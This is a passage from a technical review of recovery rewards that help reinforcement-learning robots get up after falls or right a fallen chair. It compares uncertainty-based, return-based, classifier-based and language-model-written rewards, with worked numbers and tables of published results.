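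The threshold can still be wrong in two ways. Suppose ε is 0.3 (an invented value). If an overturned robot has a distance of 0.25, it receives the task reward and may learn to scrabble along on its back. If an upright robot has a distance of 0.35, it gets −0.35 (with λ = 1) instead of the task reward for that step. The first error is probably worse, because it can make staying on the floor worthwhile. The second mostly discourages unusual but harmless ways of walking.

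SeRO+OC also doesn't show that a working robot would notice it had fallen, because the researchers placed the robots in fallen positions and started the retraining themselves. In LaMOuR, Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent already knows it is in an unfamiliar state, and they attribute the same assumption to SeRO.

Starting the retraining automatically would require a very low rate of false alarms. Ant takes 20 actions per second, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of familiar states would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average. A practical system would probably wait to retrain until the distance had stayed high for a while. That would work for a robot on its back, but it might be too slow for one about to fall.

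### Where the distance misleads

The recovery reward can guide the robot only if uncertainty falls along a route the robot can follow. Suppose a robot lying still has a distance of 0.6, and rolling over takes 20 steps at a distance of 0.9 because the network was never trained on a fast roll. With λ = 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a task reward of 5 per step, lying still forever gives a discounted return of −60, while completing the roll and resuming the task gives about 393.

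Completing the roll is best, but the robot has to discover that first. If it rolls for ten steps and falls back, its total is about −63, which is worse than if it had never tried. So until the robot first succeeds, the critic learns to rate attempts below lying still. SAC-zero would give both the same value. In a case like this, SeRO could take longer to recover than a method with no recovery reward.

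A network can also have low uncertainty in a state that is nothing like its training data. TensorFlow's *SNGP를 사용한 불확실성 인식 딥 러닝*, a tutorial on uncertainty in deep learning, uses the term "distance awareness" for how well a model's predicted probabilities reflect the distance between a new example and the training data. Some classical models, such as Gaussian processes that compare examples by distance, have this property, but deep networks often lack it. The tutorial presents changes to the network that are meant to add it.

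A short calculation shows why dropout doesn't guarantee distance awareness. Take one output that adds up the activations hⱼ of the units below it, with weights wⱼ. Dropout switches off each unit with probability p and scales up the others by 1/(1 − p) to compensate. The variance of the output is then

p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ wⱼ²hⱼ².

LaMOuR's experiments used a dropout rate of 0.1, which makes the first factor 1/9. Once training has fixed the weights, the variance depends only on how strongly the units respond. If all the activations double, the variance quadruples. If a state activates the units only weakly, the variance is low, even if the robot has never been near that state.

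Training influences both the weights and the activations, so the variance could plausibly be linked to familiarity, and SeRO's success on four robots suggests that it often is. But the variance could also reflect something else, such as speed. A robot's state includes its velocities, and a fast roll may activate more units than lying still does. That would create the kind of barrier in the example above.

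### The failures on Humanoid and PushChair

SeRO failed on both of the harder tasks in LaMOuR. The humanoid started on the floor with its torso 0.105 metres high, but its original training had ended every episode in which the torso left the range of 1 to 2 metres. PushChair started with the chair fallen over. Too little retraining probably doesn't explain the failures, since it lasted 4 million steps for the humanoid and 2 million for PushChair, compared with 1 million for each of the four simpler robots.

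Kim and colleagues attribute both failures to inaccurate uncertainty estimates in environments with more complex states and actions. They may well be right, but the comparison shows only that SeRO failed. They don't report how the uncertainty distance behaved on either task, and the failures could have several other causes.

One possible problem is the size of the reward. If the SeRO runs used the same small values of λ as LaMOuR, reducing the distance from 0.8 to 0.6 would have added just 0.01 per step to the reward on the humanoid and 0.002 on PushChair. SAC's entropy bonus could easily outweigh differences that small.

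PushChair has another problem, which even a perfect measure of distance might not solve. The robot has to move its arms to the chair before lifting it. While the arms are moving, the chair is still on the floor, and the situation as a whole may be no more familiar than before. Kim and colleagues describe the same difficulty with one of their test rewards, which depended only on the chair's tilt. The agent could start learning to approach the chair only after reaching it by chance.

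The comparison on PushChair was also uneven. The reward code written by the language model received extra measurements that Kim and colleagues say it needed, such as the distance from the arms to the nearest point on the chair. The policy still used the original state, which describes the chair only by its position, orientation and velocity. SeRO computes its distance from the policy's encoder, so it would have had to work without the extra measurements.

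A fairly easy test could separate these explanations. LaMOuR's retrained agents learned to get up and to lift the chair, so the researchers could feed the states from those recoveries into the frozen encoder and plot the uncertainty distance. If it fell steadily, the estimates would be good enough, and a larger λ or better exploration might solve the problem. If it jumped around or rose, Kim and colleagues' explanation would be much more convincing. A long flat stretch would be harder to interpret, because it could come from a poor estimate or from an accurate one that gives the robot no direction. A better estimator would help only if the estimate were poor.

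### Ensembles, random networks and density models

Several other methods can score how unfamiliar a state is, and any of them could replace dropout in SeRO. Researchers usually test them as detectors, but detecting an unfamiliar state is easier than guiding a robot out of one. A detector that scored every familiar state 0 and every unfamiliar state 1 would be perfect at detection, but as a recovery reward it would give −1 in every unfamiliar state, so the robot would have no indication of which way to go.

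An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points, or on different samples of the data. Its members should agree on familiar states and disagree on unfamiliar ones. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew compared ensemble disagreement with seven other detectors on *LunarLander*, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land softly. They fitted each detector to 30 normal runs, then tested it on 20 runs of each of nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and altered dynamics.

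Their main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen step after the fault began has a higher score than a randomly chosen step from the same part of a fault-free run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the averages over all nine faults for five of the detectors. For the false-alarm column, Mittag and colleagues set each threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps. The delays come from separate thresholds based on normal runs, and a detector that never raised the alarm was given the maximum delay of 334 steps.

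| Detector | What raises its score | AUROC | False alarms | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic dynamics ensemble | Errors in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual patterns over several steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | States that were rare in normal runs | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Differing predictions of the next state | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
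| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average normal state | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |

Ensemble disagreement performed only moderately well. The dynamics ensemble also uses several networks, but it compares their predictions with what happened, which probably explains much of its advantage when the dynamics changed. Its long delay is partly due to a cautious threshold, set at the highest score in a set of normal runs.

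Some detectors also responded to the passage of time. Ensemble disagreement tended to be higher later in a run, even when there was no fault. When Mittag and colleagues compared the later part of each fault-free run with the earlier part, they got an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.68. A recovery reward with the same flaw would penalise the agent for making normal progress with its task. The figures in the table avoid this problem because Mittag and colleagues used the same part of fault-free runs as the comparison.

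Most of the nine faults don't resemble a fall. The stuck engine control comes closest, because it drives the spacecraft into unusual positions instead of just altering the readings. Kernel density was the best detector for that fault, with an AUROC of 0.919. This is encouraging for density models, which estimate how common each state was in normal runs. But LunarLander's state has only eight numbers, compared with 111 for Ant in SeRO's experiments, and kernel density estimation becomes less reliable and needs more computation as the state grows.

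Density models can also give a flat reward far from the training data. Mittag and colleagues score a state as −log(p + ε), where p is the estimated density and ε is a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. Far from the data, p is so small that ε determines the score. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰ (an invented value), every state with a much lower density scores about 23. That score can still trigger an alarm, but a robot in such a state would get no guidance. Without ε, the score from a density based on bell curves would keep rising with distance and could guide the robot, as long as the computer could handle the extremely small densities.

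Some evidence suggests that scores can also reflect the size of a change. When Mittag and colleagues altered the spacecraft's dynamics by different amounts, the dynamics ensemble's AUROC rose from 0.608 for the mildest change to 0.927 for the strongest. A recovery reward needs a similar gradation, but between positions on the floor rather than between changes in physics.

Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, tested ensembles of critics on Ant. They altered the robot's mass and checked whether the critics disagreed more under unfamiliar masses than under familiar ones. They then widened the familiar range twice, first to five times the original mass and then to ten. Two existing methods, PBRL and RORL, failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar masses. DARL did well only before the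 first widening. EDAC separated familiar from unfamiliar masses clearly after the first widening but rarely after the second.

Danesh and colleagues' own method, UARL, separated them at all three stages because it trains the critics to disagree. On normal data, each critic learns in the usual way. On data from a simulator with altered physics, it receives a penalty for matching its own learning target:

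exp(−(Q − target)² / 2δ²), with δ = 0.01.

The penalty is 1 when the critic matches the target exactly and about 0.01 when it is off by 0.03. The critics can move away from their targets in different directions, so their estimates spread out.

Danesh and colleagues also used the critics to decide whether a policy was ready for a real four-legged robot, the ANYmal-D. They collected ten runs on the robot with a safe default policy and measured how much the critics disagreed about them. When the policy had been trained with up to 1 kg of mass added or removed, the disagreement was above their threshold, so they didn't deploy it. After further training with up to 3 kg, the disagreement fell below the threshold, and the robot completed 60-second trials on three surfaces and carried a 3 kg payload without failing. This shows that the check can approve a good policy, but nobody tried the rejected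 policy on the robot, so we don't know whether it would have failed.

Using UARL as the source of recovery rewards would lose much of SeRO's advantage. SeRO is meant for accidents that nobody foresaw, but with UARL, someone has to choose before training which physical properties to alter. If engineers knew enough to simulate the right kind of fall, they could train the robot directly to get up from it.

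Random network distillation needs no such examples. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) explains that the method trains one network on familiar data to reproduce the outputs of a target network, whose random weights stay fixed. The score for a new state is the difference between the two networks' outputs. This difference is usually larger in unfamiliar states because the first network was not trained on them. Scoring a state takes one pass through each network, while Monte Carlo dropout takes many passes.

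Researchers originally used that error to reward agents for exploring new states. A recovery reward would use its negative. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes the same reversal to keep a system near familiar data and finds that it can work well, but its experiments are on language models. It also notes a debate about how well the method detects unfamiliar inputs. OOD-RL-Bench includes neither random network distillation nor Monte Carlo dropout, so it doesn't show whether either would outperform the detectors in the table.

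Ensembles and random network distillation both seem worth trying in SeRO, and a density model might suit robots whose state can be described in a few numbers. But none of these tests measures whether the score falls as a robot gets up, so a higher AUROC is only weak evidence that a method would make a better recovery reward.

### Familiarity as a reward in other settings

Other researchers have rewarded familiarity for different purposes. In disagreement-regularised imitation learning, Brantley and colleagues (2020) train an ensemble of policies to copy an expert, then use reinforcement learning to steer the agent away from states where those policies disagree. This helps the agent stay close to situations the expert demonstrated. Berseth and colleagues' surprise-minimising reinforcement learning rewards an agent for reaching states that are likely under a model of the states it has already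 visited. The model keeps learning as the agent acts, so lying on the floor could start to count as familiar. They designed the method for unstable environments, where disruptions keep occurring unless the agent prevents them. A fallen robot may face no such disruptions, so SeRO needs a fixed record of what was familiar before the accident.

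## Using past returns to tell good states from bad

SeRO directs a robot towards familiar states, but familiar states aren't necessarily good. If a robot stumbled often during training, its network may have low uncertainty about stumbling. SRL-AR instead gives a high recovery reward when the robot's behaviour resembles experience that led to high returns.

### Sorting experience by return

SRL-AR measures this resemblance with a technique from *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The technique divides the range of possible returns into K equal bins and sorts state-action pairs (a state and the action the agent took in it) by the return that followed. If returns run from 0 to 500 and K is 10, a pair followed by a return of 430 goes into the ninth bin and a pair followed by 120 goes into the third.

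Two networks, an encoder φ and a discriminator w, then learn together. The encoder turns each pair into a list of numbers called an embedding. The discriminator takes two embeddings and estimates the probability that their pairs came from different bins. For this estimate to be accurate, the encoder has to keep information relevant to the return, but it can drop the rest. Liu and colleagues prove that an ideal such encoder preserves enough information to recover every Q-value to within one bin width, which is 50 in the example.

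They used the technique to speed up ordinary learning, not as a reward. On 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 steps of experience per game, it raised the median score from 16.7% to 18.5% of an average human's. The gain is small, but it suggests that the embeddings capture something useful.

Xie and colleagues add two terms to the loss that trains the networks. With x standing for a state-action pair, the loss is

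L = E[(w(φ(x₁), φ(x₂)) − y)²] + λ₁ · dis(φ⁺(x₁), φ⁺(x₂)) − λ₂ · dis(φ⁺(x₁), φ⁻(x₂)).

The label y is 1 if the two pairs come from different bins and 0 if they come from the same bin. If the discriminator outputs 0.7 for two pairs from different bins, the first term is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. In the other terms, "dis" is the distance between two embeddings, and λ₁ and λ₂ are constants. A plus sign marks pairs from the high-return bins, and a minus sign marks pairs from all other bins. The second term draws high-return pairs together, and the third pushes them away from the rest.

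SRL-AR needs these extra terms because the label records only whether two bins differ. The third and fourth bins count as different, just as the third and ninth do, so the first term alone does not train the encoder to place similar returns close together.

The labels can be misleading near the end of an episode. A HalfCheetah that earns 12 per step will collect about 10,800 more after step 100 of a 1,000-step episode, but only about 1,200 more after step 900. The same stride could count as high-return early on and low-return later. Xie and colleagues define returns without discounting and don't describe a correction for this. A discount factor of 0.99 would mostly confine the problem to the last few hundred steps.

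### From distances to a reward

During retraining, the recovery reward for taking action a in state s is

r = α · dis(φ(s, a), B⁻) / dis(φ(s, a), B⁺),

where B⁺ is the set of high-return bins, B⁻ is the set of remaining bins, and α is a constant (not SAC's temperature). To measure the distance from B⁺, the agent draws N stored pairs at random from each high-return bin and adds up their distances from the current pair.

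Suppose each embedding is a single number, α is 1, and the agent has drawn two low-return pairs, at 0 and 2, and two high-return pairs, at 9 and 11. The reward then depends on the current pair as follows.

| Current pair | Distance from low-return pairs | Distance from high-return pairs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 202 | 220 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 12 | 6 | 2.00 |
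| 10 | 18 | 2 | 9.00 |

The reward rises between 0 and 10, as it should, but its size near the high-return pairs depends heavily on how tightly those pairs cluster. If they were at 9.9 and 10.1, the reward would be 90 at 10 and still 2 at 7. The ratio between these rewards grows without limit as the cluster shrinks, and the second term of the loss trains the encoder to shrink the cluster.

A large ratio makes α hard to choose. If the task gives a reward of 5 per step, α has to stay below about 0.056, or a reward of 90 would make it worthwhile to hover just outside the familiar states. With α that small, a robot at 4 would receive less than 0.03 per step, which might be too little to guide it. Capping the ratio would be a simple fix.

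The first row of the table shows a different problem. A pair very far from everything has a ratio close to 1, which is better than that of a pair among the low-return experience. In training, returns are lowest just before a fall because the episode is about to end. A robot getting up may have to pass through similar half-fallen postures, so its reward could drop on the way. This is the same kind of barrier that can trap a robot under SeRO. The encoder may reduce the problem here because it takes the action as input as well as the state, and a half-fallen posture combined with a good corrective movement could have led to a high return.

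SRL-AR also relies, like SeRO, on how a network responds to states it was never trained on. Xie and colleagues' retraining procedure updates the policy but not the encoder. If the encoder learned only from the upright phase, no training has corrected its embeddings of an overturned robot, and they could be close to the high-return pairs by accident.

The paper is inconsistent about which step the reward applies to. Xie and colleagues write that the agent earns the reward for bringing its next state closer to the high-return experience, but their formula uses the current state and action. Under the formula, the encoder scores an action without the state that results from it. If the action turns out well, the next state-action pair gets a higher reward one step later, and the critic passes that value back. The difference is probably small, except on the step when the robot reaches a familiar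 state and the task reward takes over.

### Returns after retraining

Xie and colleagues tested SRL-AR on the same four robots as SeRO, starting from fallen positions. They also tested versions with only the recovery reward or only the penalty for departing from the original policy. The table shows the returns after retraining.

| Robot | SRL-AR | SeRO | Recovery reward only | Penalty only | Plain SAC |
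|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 11,378 ± 372 | 11,468 ± 765 | 9,375 ± 514 | 2,113 ± 602 | 372 ± 453 |
| Ant | 5,862 ± 802 | 5,479 ± 877 | 4,368 ± 753 | 2,479 ± 866 | 151 ± 97 |
| Walker2D | 3,833 ± 332 | 3,648 ± 412 | 3,814 ± 319 | 1,733 ± 524 | 137 ± 82 |
| Hopper | 3,532 ± 220 | 3,355 ± 378 | 2,933 ± 428 | 2,469 ± 921 | 115 ± 77 |

SRL-AR clearly works on these robots, but the final returns don't show that it is better than SeRO. Its returns are 5% to 7% higher on three robots and about 1% lower on HalfCheetah, and every difference is smaller than either method's ± value. Xie and colleagues don't report how many random seeds they used or what the ± values measure. If these are standard deviations over five seeds, the number used in SeRO's experiments, every difference is smaller than its standard error.

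On their poster, Xie and colleagues claim higher returns than SeRO only in "the early stage" of retraining. Their learning curves cover the first 40 to 70 episodes, when Walker2D's return was still around 250 or less, compared with more than 3,600 at the end for both methods. SRL-AR may well get robots moving again sooner, which would be useful because every failed attempt on a real robot takes time and wears the hardware. But without the number of seeds, it is hard to know how reliable the lead is.

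With the recovery reward alone, the agent achieves 99% of the full method's return on Walker2D, about 83% on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and 75% on Ant.

The penalty alone gives a return of 2,469 on Hopper, more than 20 times that of plain SAC, which is puzzling because the penalty pulls the robot towards a policy that never learned to get up. The likely explanation is that the two agents received different task rewards. The penalty-only agent earned nothing in unfamiliar states, so it could earn reward only by getting up. Xie and colleagues don't say what plain SAC earned there. If it received the ordinary task reward, it had the same incentive to scrabble along the floor that made SAC-env fail in SeRO's experiments. Removing that incentive could account for most of the improvement, since Kim and colleagues found that SAC-zero, which also earns nothing in unfamiliar states, did learn to recover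 on Hopper, Walker2D and Ant.

HalfCheetah fits this explanation less well. SAC-zero never recovered on it, whereas the penalty-only agent averaged 2,113. If the ± value of 602 is a standard deviation, most runs must have recovered partially, because one full success and four complete failures would give a similar average but a standard deviation above 4,000. The penalty may have helped by making the overturned robot kick vigorously, as it would when running, or the two research groups may have set up the fall differently. An agent with zero reward in unfamiliar states and no penalty would have helped to settle this, but Xie and colleagues didn't include one.

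Xie and colleagues also didn't test SeRO's uncertainty distance with SRL-AR's constant penalty. SRL-AR changes both the recovery reward and the penalty, so even a clear win over SeRO wouldn't show that past returns tell good states from bad better than uncertainty does. SRL-AR doesn't need the uncertainty estimates that Kim and colleagues blamed for SeRO's failures on harder tasks, but Xie and colleagues tested it only on the four simpler robots.

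### Familiar states and rewarding states

SeRO and SRL-AR could direct the same robot to different states. Suppose Ant spent most of its training walking slowly and galloped only a few times, at much higher speed. SeRO would probably guide it back to the slow walk, which is more familiar, while SRL-AR would guide it towards the gallop.

The gallop is a better destination only if the original policy can sustain it. SRL-AR's labels come from returns the agent obtained, and a high return may have been luck. Returns in the replay pool may also come from earlier versions of the policy, so a posture that an early version couldn't handle could be labeled low-return even though the trained agent copes with it easily. Familiarity can err in the other direction, since the agent may have visited a state thousands of times without learning to do well there.

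On the four test robots, these two guides probably agree most of the time. By the end of training, the agents run well for most of each episode, so the states they visit most often are also the ones with high rewards. This may be why SeRO and SRL-AR get such similar returns. A task in which the agent spent most of its training in mediocre states would better test the difference between the two guides.

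### A classifier as the recovery reward

Another way to measure familiarity is to train a classifier to distinguish familiar states from the states the robot is visiting now. The robot gets a higher reward when the classifier misclassifies its current state as familiar.

*A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Ahmad and Finn, 2022) uses this idea in MEDAL, a method for robots that practise without a person resetting the scene after each attempt. MEDAL trains two policies that take turns. The forward policy tries to do the task, such as closing a door. The backward policy then returns the robot and the objects to states from a few demonstrations of the task, so the forward policy can try again.

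The classifier C learns to output 1 for states from the demonstrations and 0 for states the backward policy has visited. The backward policy's reward for reaching a state s′ is −log(1 − C(s′)). An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of each would output

C(s) = p_demo(s) / (p_demo(s) + p_back(s)),

where p_demo and p_back are how often the state occurs in the demonstrations and in the backward policy's experience. If a state is nine times as common in the demonstrations, C is 0.9 and the reward is about 2.3. As the robot visits that state more often, C falls towards 0.5 and the reward towards 0.69. The robot therefore can't keep collecting a very high reward by staying in one place, as it could with a fixed encoder and SRL-AR's ratio.

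SeRO has to freeze its uncertainty network to keep the floor unfamiliar, but a classifier can keep learning because time on the floor only adds more examples labelled 0. However, the agent must store a set of familiar states for comparison.

However, a classifier can be too accurate to guide the robot. If its output C were 0.001 for a robot lying flat and 0.01 for one halfway up (invented values), the reward −log(1 − C) would rise by only 0.009 between them. The alternative reward log C would rise by 2.3, but Sharma and colleagues found that it made learning worse and less stable. They suggest that −log(1 − C) works better because it changes more gradually when C is below 0.5, where it is for most of training. But such small changes could give almost no guidance to a robot that starts far from familiar states.

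MEDAL trains the classifier with mixup, which blends pairs of states and their labels in the same proportion. This encourages the classifier's output to change gradually from one group to the other. The classifier is also small, with one hidden layer of 128 units, and MEDAL updates it only once every ten steps.

### What MEDAL achieved

Sharma and colleagues tested MEDAL on three simulated tasks with five random seeds each. The robots started afresh only once every 100,000 or 200,000 steps, instead of every few hundred. The table shows the average return of the final forward policy, where 1 is the maximum, with standard errors in brackets.

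| Method | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDAL | 0.98 (0.02) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.40 (0.16) |
| Backward policy returns to the starting states | 0.94 (0.04) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| No backward policy | 0.32 (0.17) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| No backward policy, frequent resets | 0.80 (0.11) | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) |

A backward policy helps a lot when resets are rare. MEDAL's advantage over returning to the starting states shows up mainly on the peg task, where the arm can push the peg into places that are hard to retrieve it from. Two other methods with backward policies also scored zero there. The large standard error means MEDAL's success varied a lot between seeds, and MEDAL still did far worse than an agent with frequent resets.

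To check whether the choice of target states mattered, Sharma and colleagues kept the classifier but trained it on starting states instead of whole demonstrations. The forward policy then learned more slowly. They argue that states throughout a successful run give the policy a mixture of easy and difficult places to practise from. If the same holds for a fallen robot, it should be able to return to any point in a normal stride, not just its usual starting posture.

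A later version, MEDAL++, works from camera images on a real robot arm. In *Self-Improving Robots*, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) gave it 50 demonstrations of each task and 50 of undoing it, then let it practise for 10 to 30 hours. The demonstrations for a cube-grasping task all began from a narrow range of positions. From unfamiliar positions, a policy that only imitated the demonstrations succeeded in 8% of 50 trials, while MEDAL++ succeeded in 82%. On a task of hanging a cloth on a hook, success rose from 26% to 62%, partly because the robot learned to try again after a failed grasp.

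These gains come from the whole system, including many hours of practice that the imitation policy didn't have, so they don't measure the benefit of the classifier reward alone. People also reset the scene about once an hour because the robot sometimes got stuck.

Kim and colleagues give a good reason to be cautious about applying such results to falls. In MEDAL's tasks, returning resembles the task itself. An arm that can move a mug to a coaster has already learned much of what it needs to move the mug away again, whereas an Ant that can run forwards has learned much less about turning over. MEDAL's robots also return from states that are part of their training, unlike SeRO's fallen robots.

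### Combining familiarity with value

*You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) combines the classifier with information about which familiar states are good. The robots must complete a task once, in a single run of up to 200,000 steps, in an environment that has changed since training. If they get into trouble, they have to recover without help.

Chen and colleagues point out that the old critic's estimates of how good each state is can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states. If the critic guides the robot and overestimates some of these states, the robot may drift further away from anything it knows. In a simple navigation task with an unexpected crosswind, an agent that started with its old critic and continued training with SAC reached the goal in only one of ten runs.

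Their method, QWALE, uses the critic only on stored experience, where its estimates should be more reliable. The classifier learns to separate stored states from current ones, as in MEDAL, but each stored example has the weight

exp(Q(s, a) − b),

where b is the Q-value of the robot's most recent state and action. The Q-values are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the best example counts about 2.7 times as much as the worst. The robot receives −log(1 − C(s)) in addition to its task reward. A robot far from its past experience earns more by approaching it, and a robot already among familiar states earns more by moving towards the better ones.

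Chen and colleagues compared QWALE with an unweighted classifier and with continued SAC training, using ten seeds on each of four tasks. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

| Task | QWALE | Unweighted classifier | Continued SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug from a new position | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Navigating in a crosswind | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| HalfCheetah with hurdles | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Closing a microwave and a cabinet | 8 | 6 | 6 |
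| Total out of 40 | 35 | 26 | 19 |

The differences on single tasks are small, but QWALE came first on all four and succeeded in nine more of the 40 runs than the unweighted classifier, which is unlikely to be chance. Using value information therefore seems to work better than using familiarity alone. Adding an exploration bonus to SAC didn't help overall, with 15 successes in 40 runs, so guiding the robots helped more than making their behavior more varied.

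The HalfCheetah task is the closest of the four to SeRO's experiments. Chen and colleagues modified the robot so that it could right itself after flipping, though with difficulty, and placed hurdles in its path. All ten QWALE runs finished the course. But the robot didn't start upside down, and the success counts don't show how often it flipped over or how it got up.

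## Recovery rewards written by language models

SeRO, SRL-AR and the classifier methods all calculate their rewards from stored examples of earlier behaviour. Those examples don't include the everyday knowledge that a chair lying on its side needs to be stood up. A language model can supply such knowledge and write code. In LaMOuR, a language model is given a picture of the unfamiliar state, infers what has to change, and writes the recovery reward as a short program.

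Researchers used language models to write rewards before anyone applied the idea to recovery. *TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023; a different group from the one behind SRL-AR) gave GPT-4 a description of the simulator and a one-sentence goal, such as pushing a chair to a marked position. GPT-4 then wrote a program that calculates the reward at each step. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, agents trained with these programs did about as well as agents trained with experts' hand-tuned rewards, or better. But a person still had to write the goal. Nobody can do that in advance for an accident they didn't foresee, so LaMOuR has the language model write the goal too.

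### From a picture to two programs

Before retraining starts, LaMOuR takes one picture of the scene from a fixed viewpoint outside the robot. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images and text, then works through three steps.

1. It describes in words the condition of the robot and of any object involved.
2. It receives this description along with a description of the original task. It first names a state from which the robot could do the task, then works out what the robot has to do to get there.
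3. It turns that answer into two programs. For this step, it also receives a description of the environment, which explains what the numbers in the robot's state and action mean.

One program calculates the recovery reward from the robot's action and the state that follows. The other checks whether the robot can resume its task. Kim and colleagues ask the language model for a dense reward, which rises with each bit of progress instead of arriving only at the end.

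GPT-4o isn't used after that. The two programs run unchanged at every step of retraining. Running a few lines of code takes very little compute, whereas asking a vision-language model to judge each of a million steps would be slow and expensive. An engineer can also find mistakes by reading the code, while reading a neural network's weights wouldn't reveal a misleading uncertainty distance. For example, if the recovery reward for an overturned Ant included forward speed, the engineer could spot the mistake before the robot moved.

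### The fallen chair

In PushChair, the accident is a chair lying on the floor, tilted by 90 degrees. GPT-4o described the scene correctly and concluded that the robot should set the chair upright, but it didn't mention that the robot has to reach the chair first.

GPT-4o wrote a reward that rises as the arms approach the chair, then rises further as the chair's tilt shrinks. Kim and colleagues attribute this structure to the one example in the prompt, a reward program for a different task, which showed GPT-4o how to split a reward into stages.

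In a simplified version of the staged reward, with invented constants, the first part is 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance in metres from the arms to the chair. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. GPT-4 used this formula in several of Text2Reward's programs. The second part is 1 minus the tilt divided by 90 degrees, and it counts only when the arms are within 5 centimetres of the chair.

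| Situation | Distance to chair | Tilt | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms far away | 0.50 m | 90° | 0.01 |
| Arms approaching | 0.20 m | 90° | 0.24 |
| Arms at the chair | 0.02 m | 90° | 0.90 |
| Chair half raised | 0.02 m | 45° | 1.40 |
| Chair nearly upright | 0.02 m | 15° | 1.73 |

The robot can learn from this reward before it touches the chair, because each row has a higher reward than the one above. But this depends on the constants. If the arms started a metre away, moving 10 centimetres closer would add less than 0.0002 to the reward, giving the robot almost no signal to learn from.

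After retraining, the robot placed its arms near the base of the chair, gripped the spokes, pressed down and rotated the chair until it stood. The reward depends only on distance and tilt, so the robot must have found this technique by trial and error. The language model has to specify what a recovered chair looks like, but not how two robot arms can lift one.

### Results on six accidents

Kim and colleagues tested LaMOuR on SeRO's four robots and the two harder tasks, with five random seeds each. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2D, LaMOuR's agents got back to familiar states and regained their original returns in fewer steps than SeRO's. On HalfCheetah, the two methods were about equally fast.

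Kim and colleagues attribute the faster learning to more precise guidance from the written reward. That seems plausible, but LaMOuR also replaces SeRO's graded penalty for forgetting with one that is either fully on or off. None of the baselines combines LaMOuR's reward with SeRO's penalty, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain comes from the reward.

The harder tasks give much stronger evidence. LaMOuR's agents learned to recover on both, while agents trained with SeRO, SAC-env and SAC-zero did not. The humanoid pushed against the floor with its hands to raise its upper body, then bent one knee and stood up. On PushChair, Kim and colleagues also trained an agent with Text2Reward's published reward for pushing the chair. That agent failed too, as one would expect, because the reward was designed for a chair that is already standing.

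PushChair is the only task with a reported success rate. The retrained agents succeeded in 79.8% of episodes that began with the chair on the floor, where success means getting the chair to the target and keeping it upright. The original policy succeeded in 82% of episodes that began with the chair standing. If the retrained agents still pushed a standing chair as well as the original policy did, they must have righted the fallen chair in about 97% of episodes. The original policy was the best of five training runs, so 82% was a fairly demanding standard.

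The five seeds provide little evidence of how reliably GPT-4o writes good rewards. Kim and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 0, which makes a language model give nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, so the seeds mostly measure variation in reinforcement learning, not in the code. The evidence about the code's quality comes from six accidents, and GPT-4o wrote a usable reward for all of them.

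### Leaving out the reasoning or the example

Kim and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure on PushChair and examined the code that GPT-4o then wrote.

| Version | What the code rewards |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | Approaching the chair, then reducing its tilt |
| Picture goes straight to code writing | The same, plus moving the chair to the target |
| Description goes straight to code writing | The same, plus moving the chair to the target |
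| Picture goes straight to reasoning | Approaching the chair, then reducing its tilt |
| No worked example | Reducing the chair's tilt only |

The written description in step 1 was unnecessary, since GPT-4o reasoned just as well from the picture. Without the reasoning in step 2, GPT-4o mixed the original task into the recovery reward.

The robot eventually has to move the chair to the target, but Kim and colleagues warn that rewarding this could lead the agent to push the chair there without standing it up. Suppose the simplified reward above had an extra term worth up to 1 for having the chair at the target. A robot that dragged the fallen chair there would earn 0.90 + 1 = 1.90 per step, more than the 1.73 for a nearly upright chair at the starting point. Dragging the fallen chair is the same kind of local optimum as Ant scrabbling along on its back. With λ at 0.01, the robot would earn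 only 0.019 per step for a dragged chair, so righting it would probably still be the better plan, but the robot would have to right it at least once to learn this.

Without the worked example, the code gives the robot no guidance towards the chair. The first three situations in the simplified example would all score 0.

These comparisons are only of code. Kim and colleagues didn't retrain the robot with the flawed rewards, so we don't know whether it would have failed or just taken longer. GPT-4o is also an old model. Newer models are much better at writing code and may well not need the reasoning step or the example.

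An example can also make the reward worse, as it did for GPT-4 on Text2Reward's task of opening a cabinet door, where the model left out the term for how far the door had moved. Xie and colleagues conclude that the example has to be relevant and of good quality. Such an example is easy to provide for a known task, but much harder to provide for an unexpected accident.

### Code that runs but misleads

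When Xie and colleagues ran each new program and sent any error message back to GPT-4, the share of programs with errors fell from 10% to nearly zero. But this method finds only code that crashes, so it doesn't catch a reward that runs but is missing a term.

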